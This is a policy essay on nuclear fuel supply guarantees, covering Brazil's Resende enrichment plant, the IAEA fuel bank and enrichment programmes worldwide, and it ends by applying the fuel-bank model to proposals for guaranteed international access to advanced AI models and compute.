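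Some critics suspected that Brazil was hiding where its centrifuge design came from. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* points to Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German centrifuge firm whom Brazil arrested in 1996. German authorities wanted to try him for selling blueprints to Iraq, and there was evidence that he had also helped Brazil. Brazil's science minister insisted that the technology was "100 percent Brazilian" (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test*). A wish to protect a trade secret or hide a stolen design would explain the panels without implying a plan to divert uranium.

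The dispute came while the IAEA was also demanding answers from Iran, so any concession to Brazil risked setting a precedent. But the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, said in Brazil that October that he did not consider Brazil's programme the same type as Iran's or North Korea's (Marra (2004), in *Amorim*). Brazil's good relations with Washington probably contributed to his confidence, but Brazil had also accepted inspections by Argentina.

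### How much fuel Resende makes

INB started up the plant's tenth cascade in November 2022, completing the first phase. The company says the ten cascades can meet about 70% of Angra 1's needs (Nuclear Engineering International's *INB completes first stage of uranium enrichment plant*). The Rio Times' *Brazil’s Push for Uranium Enrichment* gives 40%. The 70% figure refers to installed capacity, so the 40% figure may reflect actual production, or it may be out of date.

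Angra 1 is also the smaller of the two working reactors. If fuel needs are proportional to a reactor's capacity, Resende's contribution looks like this:

| Reactors | Capacity | Share Resende could fuel, by INB's figure | Share by the lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angra 1 | 609 MW | 70% | 40% |
| Angra 1 and 2 | 1,884 MW | 23% | 13% |
| Angra 1, 2 and 3 (unfinished) | 3,289 MW | 13% | 7% |

Brazil therefore still has to buy roughly 77% to 87% of its enrichment abroad, mainly from Russia. In 2025 Rosatom won a tender to convert and enrich uranium from Brazil's mine at Caetité, and an additional agreement in June 2026 raised the amount by 25%, according to Petronotícias' *RÚSSIA ASSINA ACORDO PARA AUMENTAR PROCESSAMENTO DE URÂNIO DO BRASIL EM 25%*. Rosatom also has a five-year supply contract and is preparing to bid again in 2027.

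The uranium in this five-year contract, for 2023 to 2027, was probably meant for enrichment at Resende. The tender was for 330 tonnes of uranium as natural, unenriched hexafluoride, according to World Nuclear News' *Rosatom to supply uranium products for Brazil's Angra plant*. Natural hexafluoride is what an enrichment plant takes in, and over five years this amount would provide about half of Angra 1's fuel. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the contract would meet 100% of the Angra station's needs, which would leave nothing for Resende to do. But the two reactors need about 400 tonnes of natural uranium a year, so 330 tonnes would last them less than a year.

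If so, the plant that was supposed to free Brazil from foreign suppliers enriches some uranium hexafluoride from Russia. Brazil mines uranium and its navy has developed conversion technology, but INB still pays foreign companies to turn its yellowcake into hexafluoride. A supplier could put pressure on Brazil by withholding that service, which would leave the centrifuges with nothing to enrich.

### Was the plant built for security of supply?

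Brazilian officials have long said that the country enriches uranium to secure its own fuel supply, and American researchers accepted the argument in part. PNNL's *Economic and Non-proliferation Policy Considerations of Uranium Enrichment in Brazil and Argentina* (2008) names self-sufficiency and an assured fuel supply as the basis of both countries' programmes since the 1970s. In *Why is Brazil enriching uranium?*, Cabrera-Palmer and Rothwell (2008) thought the Resende plant was unlikely to compete internationally but would guarantee uninterrupted fuel for the Angra 1 and 2 reactors. Brazil planned for Resende to start supplying both reactors in 2010 and was considering seven more nuclear plants.

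Resende still could not supply even the smaller reactor 12 years after that date. A government that expected a cutoff would surely have built faster. It would also have hesitated to buy most of its enrichment from one country, especially after Russia invaded Ukraine and the fuel trade became more political. Ferrás Álvarez (2026) reports in *Rusa Rosatom estará en licitación para suministrar uranio a Brasil* that INB told a Russian newspaper it chooses the best-priced bid that meets its requirements. Choosing suppliers this way suggests that INB trusts the market.

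Goldemberg had a better version of the argument. He described Resende as a "reserve", a small plant that Brazil could expand if it lost its imports and that also satisfied national pride at little expense. But after inaugurating the plant, INB took 16 years to expand it to ten cascades, and Brazil's reactors could not run that long without new fuel.

INB now plans 30 more cascades, enough to supply Angra 1 and 2 by 2033 and Angra 3 by 2037 (Nuclear Engineering International's *Brazil signs contracts for expansion of its uranium enrichment plant*). The expansion would cost 7 billion reais, or $1.3 billion, according to The Rio Times. By the earlier method, a year without fuel for Angra 1 and 2 would cost Brazil about $750 million in lost electricity. If the government put the chance of a cutoff at 20%, insurance against it would be worth $150 million. The expansion would also save Brazil perhaps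 $24 million a year on foreign enrichment at the March 2022 price, not counting the cost of running the plant.

A stockpile would be much cheaper protection. $1.3 billion would buy enough LEU to run both reactors for about 16 years at the price Rauf estimated in 2015 for the IAEA's bank, or about eight years if prices have doubled since then.

Security of supply may still have mattered in the 1970s, when Brazil planned to build eight German reactors and had few sellers to choose from. Goldemberg estimated that a country needs about ten large reactors before its own enrichment starts to make economic sense. Brazil has never had more than two, but it continued with a plan designed for a much larger fleet.

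### A submarine, exports and standing

In his 1975 telegram, Crimmins listed four long-term aims behind Brazil's nuclear policy: a secure electricity supply, an enrichment industry that could export, a high-technology industrial base, and the option of building a nuclear explosive. Brazilian leaders still openly pursue the first three.

The submarine project, which the navy later revived, combines several of these reasons. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva said during a visit to the navy's nuclear centre in August 2026 that the submarine would help Brazil to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes and "sell to the world" (in translation, from RTP's *Lula da Silva defende enriquecimento de urânio no Brasil para fins pacíficos* (2026)). He also said that Brazil must have the strength to say no. Sovereignty was an obvious theme because Lula was campaigning for re-election during a quarrel with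 Washington, and his government feared an American military intervention. But the project is much older than the quarrel and had cost almost 30 billion reais by 2021, according to The Rio Times. Kassenova concludes that Brazil wants the submarine above all to improve its international standing, although the navy also talks of protecting the coast and offshore resources.

In a United Nations working paper for the NPT's tenth review conference, Brazil described its nuclear submarine project as fully indigenous, including the reactor and its fuel. Article 13 of Brazil's safeguards agreement lets it use nuclear material in a submarine if it agrees with the IAEA on special procedures for the time the material is there. This creates a gap in inspection, because inspectors cannot simply board a warship at sea and check its reactor. Brazil says it will use low-enriched uranium (LEU), but LEU enriched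 to just under 20% has already undergone most of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade.

In December 2021 Brazil asked the IAEA to begin talks on these procedures, and the agency was still reporting on them in 2024 (IAEA, 2024). The two sides do not appear to have announced an agreement. South Korea told the IAEA in 2026 that it wanted similar talks for its planned submarines (The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement*, 2026), so Brazil's terms could affect other countries.

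The talks also touch on Brazil's refusal to sign an Additional Protocol. Diplomats in Vienna have told the Brazilian newspaper Folha that the IAEA would be unlikely to approve the submarine procedures without one. Brazil has given different reasons for refusing. In 2004 Foreign Minister Celso Amorim said that it did not want to reveal its technological advances yet. Kassenova found a decade later that the main reason was fairness, because Brazil sees no reason to accept new obligations while the nuclear powers fail to disarm. Brazil's view that the Non-Proliferation Treaty is unfair also helps to explain why it tried to broker a fuel swap for Iran in 2010. That view seems sincere, but in 1978 Geisel was willing to consider joining the treaty in exchange for centrifuges.

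Exports are a weaker reason. Brazil has about 309,000 tonnes of uranium reserves and would earn more per tonne by selling the uranium enriched. INB has sold some enriched uranium to Argentina (DefesaNet), but as long as Resende covers less than a quarter of Brazil's own needs, Brazil must replace every kilogram it exports with uranium enriched abroad.

The fourth aim on Crimmins's list was a weapons option. He expected Brazil to develop its technology until it could build an explosive relatively soon after deciding to. In one sense it has done so. By the earlier figures, a plant that meets 70% of Angra 1's needs has a capacity of roughly 45,000 to 60,000 SWU a year, which in theory could produce enough weapon-grade uranium for about nine to twelve bombs. But Brazil's behaviour since 1991 doesn't suggest that this is the plant's purpose. Two sets of inspectors, one of them partly Argentine,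 check the plant, and they trained together at Resende in December 2025 (ABACC (2025)). Unlike Iran, Brazil is not known to have stockpiled uranium that its reactors cannot use.

### Could a fuel guarantee have changed Brazil's mind?

Goldemberg predicted in 2007 that an IAEA fuel bank would discourage Brazil from enlarging its plant at Resende. Brazil abstained in the vote to create the bank, which opened in 2019. INB then finished the first phase of the plant and planned to quadruple the number of cascades. The bank may have affected how quickly Brazil built, but money is a likelier explanation for the pace, since Kassenova found the nuclear industry more ambitious than the government, which had to pay.

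A guarantee would have offered Brazil's power stations something the market already provided. It would have been useless for the submarine, because the IAEA bank's terms rule out any military use of its fuel. The navy needs uranium free of foreign consent rights, and the surest way to get it is to enrich it at home. A guarantee also could not have given Brazil an export industry, and an offer that divided countries into suppliers and customers would have confirmed Brazil's complaint about inequality.

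Offering Brazil technology might have achieved more, at least in the 1970s. If West Germany had been free to sell centrifuges in 1978 on condition that Brazil joined the NPT, Brazil might have accepted international inspection of all its nuclear material 16 years earlier than it did, though it would still have ended up with an enrichment plant.

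## Did supply guarantees reduce the number of enrichment programmes?

Iran and Brazil both kept enriching uranium regardless of the fuel other countries offered them. But if a country decided not to build an enrichment plant because of a guarantee, there would be no plant to study, so these two refusals do not show that guarantees never work.

Supply guarantees reduced the number of enrichment programmes only if some state would have built an enrichment plant but did not, because it trusted a promise of fuel. The best evidence would be a cabinet paper showing that ministers considered a plant and dropped it because their supply was assured. Nobody seems to have produced such a paper for the fuel banks. Weaker evidence would be that states with secure fuel start enrichment programmes less often than similar states without it, or that new programmes become rarer after a guarantee comes into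 force.

### Who enriched, and what fuel could they buy?

About twenty states have enriched uranium or seriously tried. Many of them worked in secret, so the dates are approximate.

| Serious work began | States | Reliable foreign fuel at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| 1940s | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | No power reactors yet |
| 1950s | France, China | No reactors that needed enriched uranium |
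| 1950s | West Germany, Netherlands | Yes, American |
| 1960s–70s | Japan, Italy, Sweden | Yes, American |
| 1960s | Australia, South Africa | No power reactors |
| 1970s | India, Brazil | American, but increasingly in doubt |
| 1970s | Pakistan, Argentina | Not needed, because their reactors ran on natural uranium |
| 1980s | Iraq, Iran, Libya | No working power reactors |
| 1990s | North Korea | No working power reactors |

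The entry for West Germany and the Netherlands describes their position around 1970, when they committed themselves to commercial plants. (The table leaves out Israel, which has never confirmed a programme, and laboratory experiments such as one that South Korean scientists ran in 2000.)

Thirteen of the twenty countries had no reactor that needed enriched uranium when they began their enrichment programmes. Some of them, including Iran, planned to build such reactors, but most wanted a weapon or the option to build one, so a promise of reactor fuel was of little use to them. Only India and Brazil depended on foreign enrichment and had good reason to doubt that the supply was reliable.

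The other five worked on enrichment even though they could buy American fuel and had no particular reason to fear losing access to it. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, describes the early German and Dutch centrifuge work as commercial and says its eventual aim was to end dependence on American supplies.

That choice had consequences beyond Europe. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the spread of the centrifuge from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea. If an offer had persuaded the Dutch and the Germans to remain customers in 1970, it might also have delayed those four later programmes. It is hard to see what the offer could have been, since they already had cheap fuel and long contracts.

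The timing doesn't suggest that fuel banks caused the slowdown either, because most of it came before Russia filled the Angarsk reserve in 2010. Of the twenty states, seven began in the 1940s and 1950s, nine in the 1960s and 1970s, three in the 1980s and one in the 1990s. In 2006 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, warned of "another 20 or 30 States" that could make weapons at short notice. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, points out that this forecast was conditional on more countries having their own enrichment or reprocessing plants.

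Since the Angarsk reserve opened in 2010, no new state is known to have started enriching uranium, but this is weak evidence that the guarantees worked. One state started in the twenty years before the reserve opened. At that rate, we would expect 0.8 new states in the sixteen years since, and the chance of seeing none would be about 45% even if the guarantees had no effect.

A list of states that tried to enrich uranium also does not show which states were dissuaded from trying. Of the 31 countries with nuclear power, about twenty either buy their enrichment or use reactors that need none. Any states that supply guarantees dissuaded would be among these.

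### What the quantitative studies found

None of the main political science studies of nuclear plants and weapons programmes tests the effect of fuel banks directly, but several offer evidence on whether secure fuel supplies could have reduced the number of enrichment programmes.

Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) tried to list every known enrichment and reprocessing plant from 1939 to 2012. One version of their data, documented in *nl_1.2_df*, has 253 plants. They found that 31 countries had developed the ability to build nuclear bombs and that only ten of these acquired them. Their total of 31 is higher than twenty because it includes reprocessing, even on a laboratory scale. In a later book, Fuhrmann separated countries that could produce only grams of bomb material from those that could make enough for a weapon. Lodgaard reports in a review of the book that, by this count, 13 countries reached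 the lower level, ten reached the higher one, and another ten acquired bombs.

Most of the restraint in these figures therefore came after a state had acquired some sensitive technology. A fuel guarantee is supposed to work earlier, by making the technology unnecessary. So the small number of nuclear-armed states, though often taken as a success for the whole non-proliferation system, is little evidence of whether fuel guarantees work.

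#### Fuel as leverage

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, used yearly data on each country from 1954 to 2000 to test whether nuclear power makes a state more likely to seek weapons. Countries with a power reactor running or under construction had a 0.51% chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, compared with 0.20% for the others. That gap rests on about four cases, including Iran, whose reactor project was dormant at the time. When Miller controlled for wealth and industrial capacity, the gap shrank and was far from statistically significant. He acknowledges that with so few cases he could have missed a moderate effect.

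Miller argues that a power programme makes building a bomb technically easier but politically harder. Foreign intelligence services watch power programmes closely. In a set of 60 declassified American assessments, analysts underestimated a weapons programme 15% of the time if the country also had a power programme, and 52% of the time if it did not. A power programme also depends on supplies that other governments can cut off. When Miller wrote, only twelve countries made fuel rods for light-water reactors, and eleven of them belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

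Taiwan is his clearest example. In 1977 its officials met to discuss American demands over its nuclear work. Most of them said that Taiwan had to accept, because nuclear power would soon provide half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea gave up its weapons programme in the same decade, partly because the United States and Canada threatened its supply of fuel and reactors. (Washington also threatened both governments with the loss of military protection, so fuel was not the only pressure.)

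Taiwan gave way because its fuel was insecure, which is awkward for supporters of guarantees. If it had been promised fuel that no government could interrupt, Washington would have had one less threat to use. Nobody has found a way to give a buyer complete security and still keep leverage over it. The IAEA's bank keeps some leverage by refusing states with open safeguards issues, but this makes it less reassuring to a state that fears a politically motivated accusation.

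Sweden is a milder case of the same dependence. Its nuclear programme began in the late 1940s and was intended to produce plutonium for weapons as a by-product. By 1963 Swedish officials had concluded that reactors using American enriched uranium made more financial sense than their own natural-uranium design. The United States had kept the price low to encourage such choices, and the fuel came with inspections. Miller considers this dependence a significant reason, among several, that Sweden never built a bomb. Cheap supply changed what Sweden built, although the country still worked on centrifuges later.

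#### Who sells the plants

*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Eliza Gheorghe, 2019) identifies the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. It argues that competition among suppliers lets a buyer demand better technology with fewer conditions. India did this in the 1950s by keeping the Americans, Soviets, British, Canadians and French all hoping for its business. For example, it let the Americans know what the Soviets were offering, and got a better financial package from the Americans as a result.

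The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which Gheorghe describes as a cartel, ended much of the competition among suppliers after 1975, and sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply. Of the ten states that have built nuclear weapons, seven had done so by 1974.

Her findings suggest that competition to sell enriched uranium makes it less necessary for a country to own an enrichment plant, but that competition to sell plants makes it easier to get one. Since the late 1970s, the main exporters have mostly competed for fuel contracts and withheld the plants. This fits the dates in the table better than the fuel banks do. It is only a correlation, though, and slower reactor construction and growing NPT membership over much the same period could also explain the dates.

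Gheorghe expects the cartel to weaken as great-power rivalry returns, and there are signs of this. Brennan (2025), in *Regaining U.S. Nuclear Energy Dominance*, wrote that Washington was considering a concession on Saudi enrichment to compete with China. The agreement Washington signed in July 2026 leaves that possibility open.

#### How hard is a centrifuge?

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) doubts that controls on technology can hold at all. He concludes from the history of centrifuge work in twenty countries that nearly any state could now build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. Fourteen countries managed it with only modest resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Kemp told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Running a research programme competently remains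 difficult, and Libya and possibly Iraq failed for that reason.

If Kemp is right, most states that do not enrich have decided against it. A guarantee could have influenced that decision, but other reasons could equally explain it. Kemp's view also seems to contradict Gheorghe's, since a cartel can't withhold what buyers can make themselves.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because basic centrifuges can enrich enough uranium for bombs but are impractical for making reactor fuel. The early European machines delivered 1 SWU a year or less, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, while Urenco's best approach 100. At 1 SWU each, it takes about 4,800 machines to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. Fuelling one large reactor takes about 140,000, and buying that enrichment instead would have cost about $13 million a year at the March 2022 price.

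A state that only wants fuel therefore needs advanced machines, which exporters will not sell it and which it would struggle to develop, while a state that wants a weapons option can use primitive ones. Guarantees give the first kind of state another reason not to build an enrichment plant, but it already had plenty, and they do little to dissuade the second. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the second kind of state may want a plant for bargaining. Having one shortens the time needed to make a bomb, so a threat to make a bomb becomes more credible and can win concessions even if the state never carries it out.

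### Other reasons not to build

Cost can explain nearly every case of a country that has nuclear power but does not enrich uranium. Goldemberg estimates that enrichment starts to make economic sense at about ten large reactors, and only three of these countries have that many: Canada, South Korea and Ukraine. Canada does not need to enrich uranium for itself because its reactors burn natural uranium. Countries with fewer reactors could not expect to recover the cost of a plant unless they found export customers, as the Netherlands did.

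South Korea has wanted enrichment for years, but American consent rights, its dependence on American protection and its agreement with North Korea have held it back.

Ukraine is the closest case to a possible success for a supply guarantee. It joined Russia's enrichment centre at Angarsk and built no enrichment plant of its own, but it probably would not have built one even without the centre. It had inherited Soviet reactors and a Russian fuel supplier, and it had little money for a new industry. Its quota at Angarsk was also tiny compared with its needs.

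Alliance pressure worked on Taiwan and South Korea, but an American alliance does not by itself stop a state from enriching uranium. Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands and Japan all enriched it while they were close allies. Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, thinks a shared norm may have done more than alliances, export controls or sanctions to keep states from building bombs. But the norm against enrichment is much weaker, since the NPT does not prohibit enrichment and respected countries do it for profit.

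The competitive fuel market probably did more than any formal guarantee to reduce the number of enrichment programmes. As long as several sellers have spare capacity, a buyer that quarrels with one can go to another. Brennan notes that many importing countries have declared an interest in controlling their own fuel cycle but then bought from Russia or China. Russia makes buying especially easy for newcomers because it builds the reactor, supplies the fuel and takes the used fuel away. It is also reportedly financing 90% of two reactors in Bangladesh that will cost at least $12.6 billion, according to Helmeci and Goldman (2025), in *Reframing the U.S. Role in a New Nuclear Renaissance*. A government that accepts such a package has little reason to consider enriching its own uranium for decades, but it also becomes heavily dependent on one supplier.

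### Success or irrelevance?

No state has asked the IAEA's bank for fuel, but this does not show whether the bank has reassured governments about their supply. They would also have made no requests if they had ignored the bank.

Deposit insurance is also hard to judge by how often it is used. It works largely by preventing bank runs, so a long period without claims can be a sign of success. Economists can, however, check whether insured depositors leave their money in place when uninsured ones rush to withdraw. The equivalent evidence for a fuel bank would be a change in how governments and utilities prepare for a cutoff. Utilities in countries that qualify might hold smaller stocks of fuel. A government planning its first reactor might tell its parliament that the bank made an enrichment plant unnecessary, or lenders might charge less interest. The clearest evidence would come from a real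 cutoff, especially if the bank delivered on time and other governments then dropped plans to enrich.

If the bank is irrelevant, governments will keep making the same choices without mentioning it. So far, this is closer to what has happened. Since the bank opened, Brazil has planned a large expansion of its enrichment plant, and Saudi Arabia and South Korea have pressed for the right to enrich. The United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment a decade before the bank opened.

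None of these countries is quite the customer the bank was designed for. Saudi Arabia has no reactors, South Korea has far more than the bank could supply, and Brazil already had centrifuges. The bank can most help small countries that are new to nuclear power, but they would almost certainly not build an enrichment plant anyway. It might still be worth the $150 million that donors paid if it one day keeps a small country's power station running. That would improve energy security but have little effect on the number of enrichment plants.

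### The response to Russia since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested how governments behave when they stop trusting a major supplier. Russia had 44% of the world's enrichment capacity that year, and its customers included rich countries that could afford alternatives.

In May 2024, the United States passed a law banning imports of Russian enriched uranium. The ban took effect that August, but the government could grant waivers until the end of 2027 to buyers with no other viable source. Russia still provided 20% of the enrichment that American reactor owners bought in 2024. American politicians had decided that depending on Russia was unacceptable, but they allowed it to continue while they lacked a replacement.

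The replacement is mostly new capacity at existing Western plants. These are the main expansions that Urenco and France's Orano announced in 2023:

| Plant | Added capacity per year | Planned timing |
|---|---|---|
| Urenco, New Mexico | 0.7 million SWU | 2025–27 |
| Urenco, Almelo (Netherlands) | 0.75 million SWU | From 2027 |
| Orano, Tricastin (France) | 2.5 million SWU | From 2028 |

Together they would add nearly 4 million SWU a year, more than the roughly 3 million that Russia sold to American reactor owners in 2024. The uranium in the IAEA's bank took at most about 640,000 SWU to enrich, which the new capacity could supply in two months. Orano put the cost of its expansion at about €1.7 billion, or €680 per SWU of yearly capacity.

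Canada, France, Japan, Britain and the United States together pledged $4.2 billion for enrichment and conversion, though Helmeci and Goldman note that the five governments did not say where the money would come from. Brennan cites a $2.7 billion American programme, announced in 2024, for the domestic fuel supply. The United States had given the IAEA's fuel bank $49.5 million, less than a fiftieth of that amount.

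The comparison is a little unfair to the bank, because domestic plants also bring jobs and sales, and the American navy needs uranium with no foreign conditions attached. But fear of a cutoff alone could justify much of the spending. Russia's share of American purchases in 2024 was enough for about 21 large reactors, and by the method used earlier, losing those reactors for a year would cost some $8.6 billion in lost electricity. Spending $2.7 billion to avoid this makes sense if the chance of such a loss is at least about one in three. The insurance motive is therefore substantial for a fleet of 90 or more reactors, though it looked weak for Brazil's two.

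Countries without enrichment plants reacted differently. Several in eastern Europe run Soviet-designed reactors and had bought their fuel assemblies from Russia. Bulgaria, Finland and the Czech Republic signed contracts with the American company Westinghouse in 2022 to get a second supplier, and Slovakia did the same in 2023. None of them is known to have begun an enrichment programme.

Westinghouse could take their orders because it had started work on fuel for these reactors in the 1990s. For years this looked like a poor investment. Finnish and Czech operators tried its fuel and went back to Russian fuel, and in 2007 Westinghouse shelved one design after losing two bids. The European Union paid €2 million to revive that design in 2015 and has since put more than €30 million into two further projects. France's Framatome, which began later, cannot yet make the assemblies independently and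 may have to use Russian technology under licence. Hungary, which signed with Framatome in 2024, may therefore remain partly dependent on Russia.

No government in either group relied on the IAEA's bank, whose rules would have required them to try other sellers first. The countries that could afford more enrichment capacity of their own paid for it, although several had spent years recommending supply guarantees to others. Their new plants could protect small buyers better than the bank does, because they would add enough capacity outside Russia's control to supply about 28 large reactors. But in a shortage, the plants' owners might serve their own utilities first, as the United States did in 1974.

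## What would a guarantee of access to AI have to contain?

Rich countries responded to their dependence on Russian enrichment by paying for new plants of their own. Few of them could do the same with advanced AI. The United States has roughly three quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters and China has about 15%, according to Epoch AI figures cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). That leaves about a tenth for everyone else. Most governments will therefore use models trained abroad. Several researchers have proposed ways to give them access, and some of the proposals borrow openly from the nuclear system.

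### Who has drawn the comparison

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) cite the IAEA's fuel bank as a precedent for a "Frontier AI Collaborative", which would develop advanced models or buy access to them from companies, then distribute access to countries the market serves badly. Their list of models for the Collaborative includes the bank, as an organisation that holds a powerful technology, and Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries. They don't work out how the bank's rules would carry over, but they suggest offering membership to states that agree to regulate AI more strictly or to restrict its military use. They also worry that the Collaborative might spread dangerous technology.

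*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is modelled on Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. It proposes that member states regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use export controls to stop non-members from building high-risk models. The benefits, which might include subsidised use of models, dedicated computing capacity or cash, are meant to compensate members for the burden of regulation. A member that broke the rules could lose access to chips and models.

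*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) emphasizes chips more. An international agency would check each country's AI regulation, and only countries that passed could import large numbers of the newest AI chips. Those countries could go on training their own models. Belfield also explores a joint American-led project that would concentrate the largest training runs among allies.

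*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, is a broader survey that covers sharing computing power and other inputs, the use of finished models, and money. It notes that a state might do better to cut its own AI investment and accept the benefits than to enter a risky race, but it presents this as a possible effect, not a requirement. It also warns that a ban on developing competing models, or a duty to use only the provider's cloud service, could prevent the recipient from ever becoming independent. India accepted a similar exclusivity clause for Tarapur, and then needed American agreement to find another supplier.

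The Machine Intelligence Research Institute considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction. Its proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), would go much further and have every state forgo large-scale training. It suggests access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as one incentive to join.

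| Proposal | What a state would get | What it would owe | Must it forgo its own advanced AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Access to advanced models | Possibly stricter regulation or limits on military AI | No |
| O'Keefe | Shared benefits, access to chips | Safety regulation and export controls | No, but members would try to stop non-members |
| Belfield | The newest chips | Approved regulation, with monitoring | No, if it passes the checks |
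| Dennis and colleagues | Computing power, use of models or money | Depends on the scheme | No, though it might choose to invest less |
| Scher and colleagues | Security, infrastructure for permitted uses | Monitoring of chips, limits on research | Yes, above a set scale of training |

Only the last proposal would require anything like giving up enrichment, and it would require the same of the United States and China. In this it is closer to ElBaradei's plan, which covered the states that already had enrichment plants, than to Bush's, which exempted them. But the United States and China would at first be the only members of the council in charge. The other proposals mostly require good conduct, as the IAEA's bank does.

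### The fuel bank's features, applied to AI

A guarantor could promise a state at least three things. One is the use of a hosted model, which runs in the developer's data centre and answers requests over the internet. Another is reserved computing capacity, meaning chips set aside for the state to run or train models on. The guarantor could also arrange for a third party to hold a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, in escrow and release it if the developer stopped serving the state.

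| Feature | IAEA fuel bank | Hosted model | Reserved computing capacity | Weights in escrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | IAEA | The developer | An international body or a group of states | The developer; the escrow agent holds a copy |
| Host | Kazakhstan | Wherever the developer's servers are | A state with enough power and good connections | A state that can protect the copy from theft |
| Stock | 90 tonnes of LEU | A quota of requests | A number of chips | One copy of each current model |
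| Trigger | Political cutoff, with no other source | Loss of access or a drop in quality | Loss of the state's usual cloud service | Withdrawal of the model for political reasons |
| Decision-maker | Director General | An arbiter, within hours | The body that owns the chips | A majority of several key-holders |
| Price | Full replacement cost | The developer's normal price | Running costs and new chips | A licence fee |
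| Conditions | Peaceful use, no further enrichment | Rules of use, which the developer enforces | No training above an agreed scale | No copying or further training |

Owning its uranium lets the IAEA release it without the seller's approval. An international body could own chips outright in the same way. With a hosted model, it would have only a contract, because the developer would still run the machines. An escrow contract would have to exclude any right of the developer or its government to approve each release, which would be the equivalent of flags on uranium.

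Few countries could act as host. Gomes cites a count of 39 countries with public cloud data centres, of which 30 offer the chips that AI needs. Putting the servers in a neutral country would also achieve little if the developer's own government could order the developer to stop. According to Lawfare, the US government gave Anthropic such an order in June 2026.

Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the $150 million that donors gave the fuel bank would buy a stock of about 4,800 chips, before paying for a building or electricity. If a model were held in escrow instead, a single copy would be enough for any number of countries, but each would still need chips and engineers to run it. The fuel bank has a similar gap, because its uranium must still be fabricated into fuel. Dennis and colleagues argue that any one AI resource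 is worth little without the others, and note that about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access.

The event that triggers the guarantee would be much harder to define than it is for uranium. A fuel delivery either arrives or doesn't, but a developer could keep a service running but make it slower, substitute a weaker model or refuse more requests. The guarantee would have to set a minimum standard of service, which neutral testers could check by sending the same questions from several countries and comparing the answers. It would also have to deal with models withdrawn for safety reasons. One workable rule would be to cover these withdrawals only when the developer cuts off foreign customers but keeps serving customers at home.

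Someone would then have to decide quickly, because a hospital or tax office that relies on a hosted model would notice a cutoff within minutes. The fuel bank can take months, since a reactor with fresh fuel can keep running in the meantime. For chips, Belfield describes a form of "multiparty control" in which a large training run starts only after every party has approved it cryptographically. A guarantee should require only some of the key-holders to approve a release, say any three out of five, because requiring all of them would give each supplier a veto.

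The IAEA's Director General can also look up whether a country has a clean safeguards record. No inspectorate keeps such a record for AI, so whoever decided on a release would have to judge the country's conduct without one, during a dispute. Belfield's agency would keep one, though Belfield expects the agency to take years or decades to build.

The fuel bank's rule that the buyer pays replacement cost would work for chips and, roughly, for hosted use, though it might still exclude the poorest countries. Dennis and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month, which was 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. The rule doesn't suit weights, because copying them is practically free, but a developer loses its exclusive hold on an expensive product when someone releases them. Belfield estimated in 2024 that a leading training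 run cost $10 million to $100 million, and expected that to reach $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade if the trend continued. No developer would hand over a copy without a promise of compensation on roughly that scale.

Conditions would be simple to enforce on a hosted model because the developer sees every request, but this also gives governments a reason not to send it confidential files. On reserved chips, the operator could classify workloads to detect large training runs without reading their content. Conditions on escrowed weights would be difficult to enforce, because a state that has received a copy can use it however it wants. Gomes describes secure hardware that runs a model without revealing its weights, but most of it still relies on ordinary processors. In the tests Gomes cites, AI chips were on average about 12 times as fast as ordinary processors, so the method does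 not yet suit the largest models.

The best design may be a combination, in which a neutral operator holds the weights and runs them on its own chips, and the state that has lost its supply sends requests as it would to any hosted model. This would prevent the state from getting a copy it could misuse and the developer from switching the service off. But the operator would become a tempting target for spies, and the developer would have to keep sending it new models.

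### A stored model goes out of date

The LEU delivered to Kazakhstan in 2019 is as good today as when it arrived, but AI models become outdated very quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a service that costs $100 million today would cost less than $600,000 in two years. A promise of continued access to one particular model would soon be very cheap to keep, but it would also be of little value to the recipient.

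Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, further shorten the useful life of a stored model. The best are now some months behind the strongest closed models. If the lag is six months and a developer stops updating its escrow deposit on the day a dispute begins, the stored model would be better than anything the state could get for free for about six months, after which the guarantee would add nothing. The fuel bank, by comparison, could keep a country's only reactor running for three years or more.

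A useful guarantee would therefore have to define the promised model relative to the frontier, for example as no more than three months older than the best one on sale in the developer's own country. But the customer would then still depend on the supplier to keep delivering new models during a dispute, which is the dependence a stock is supposed to remove.

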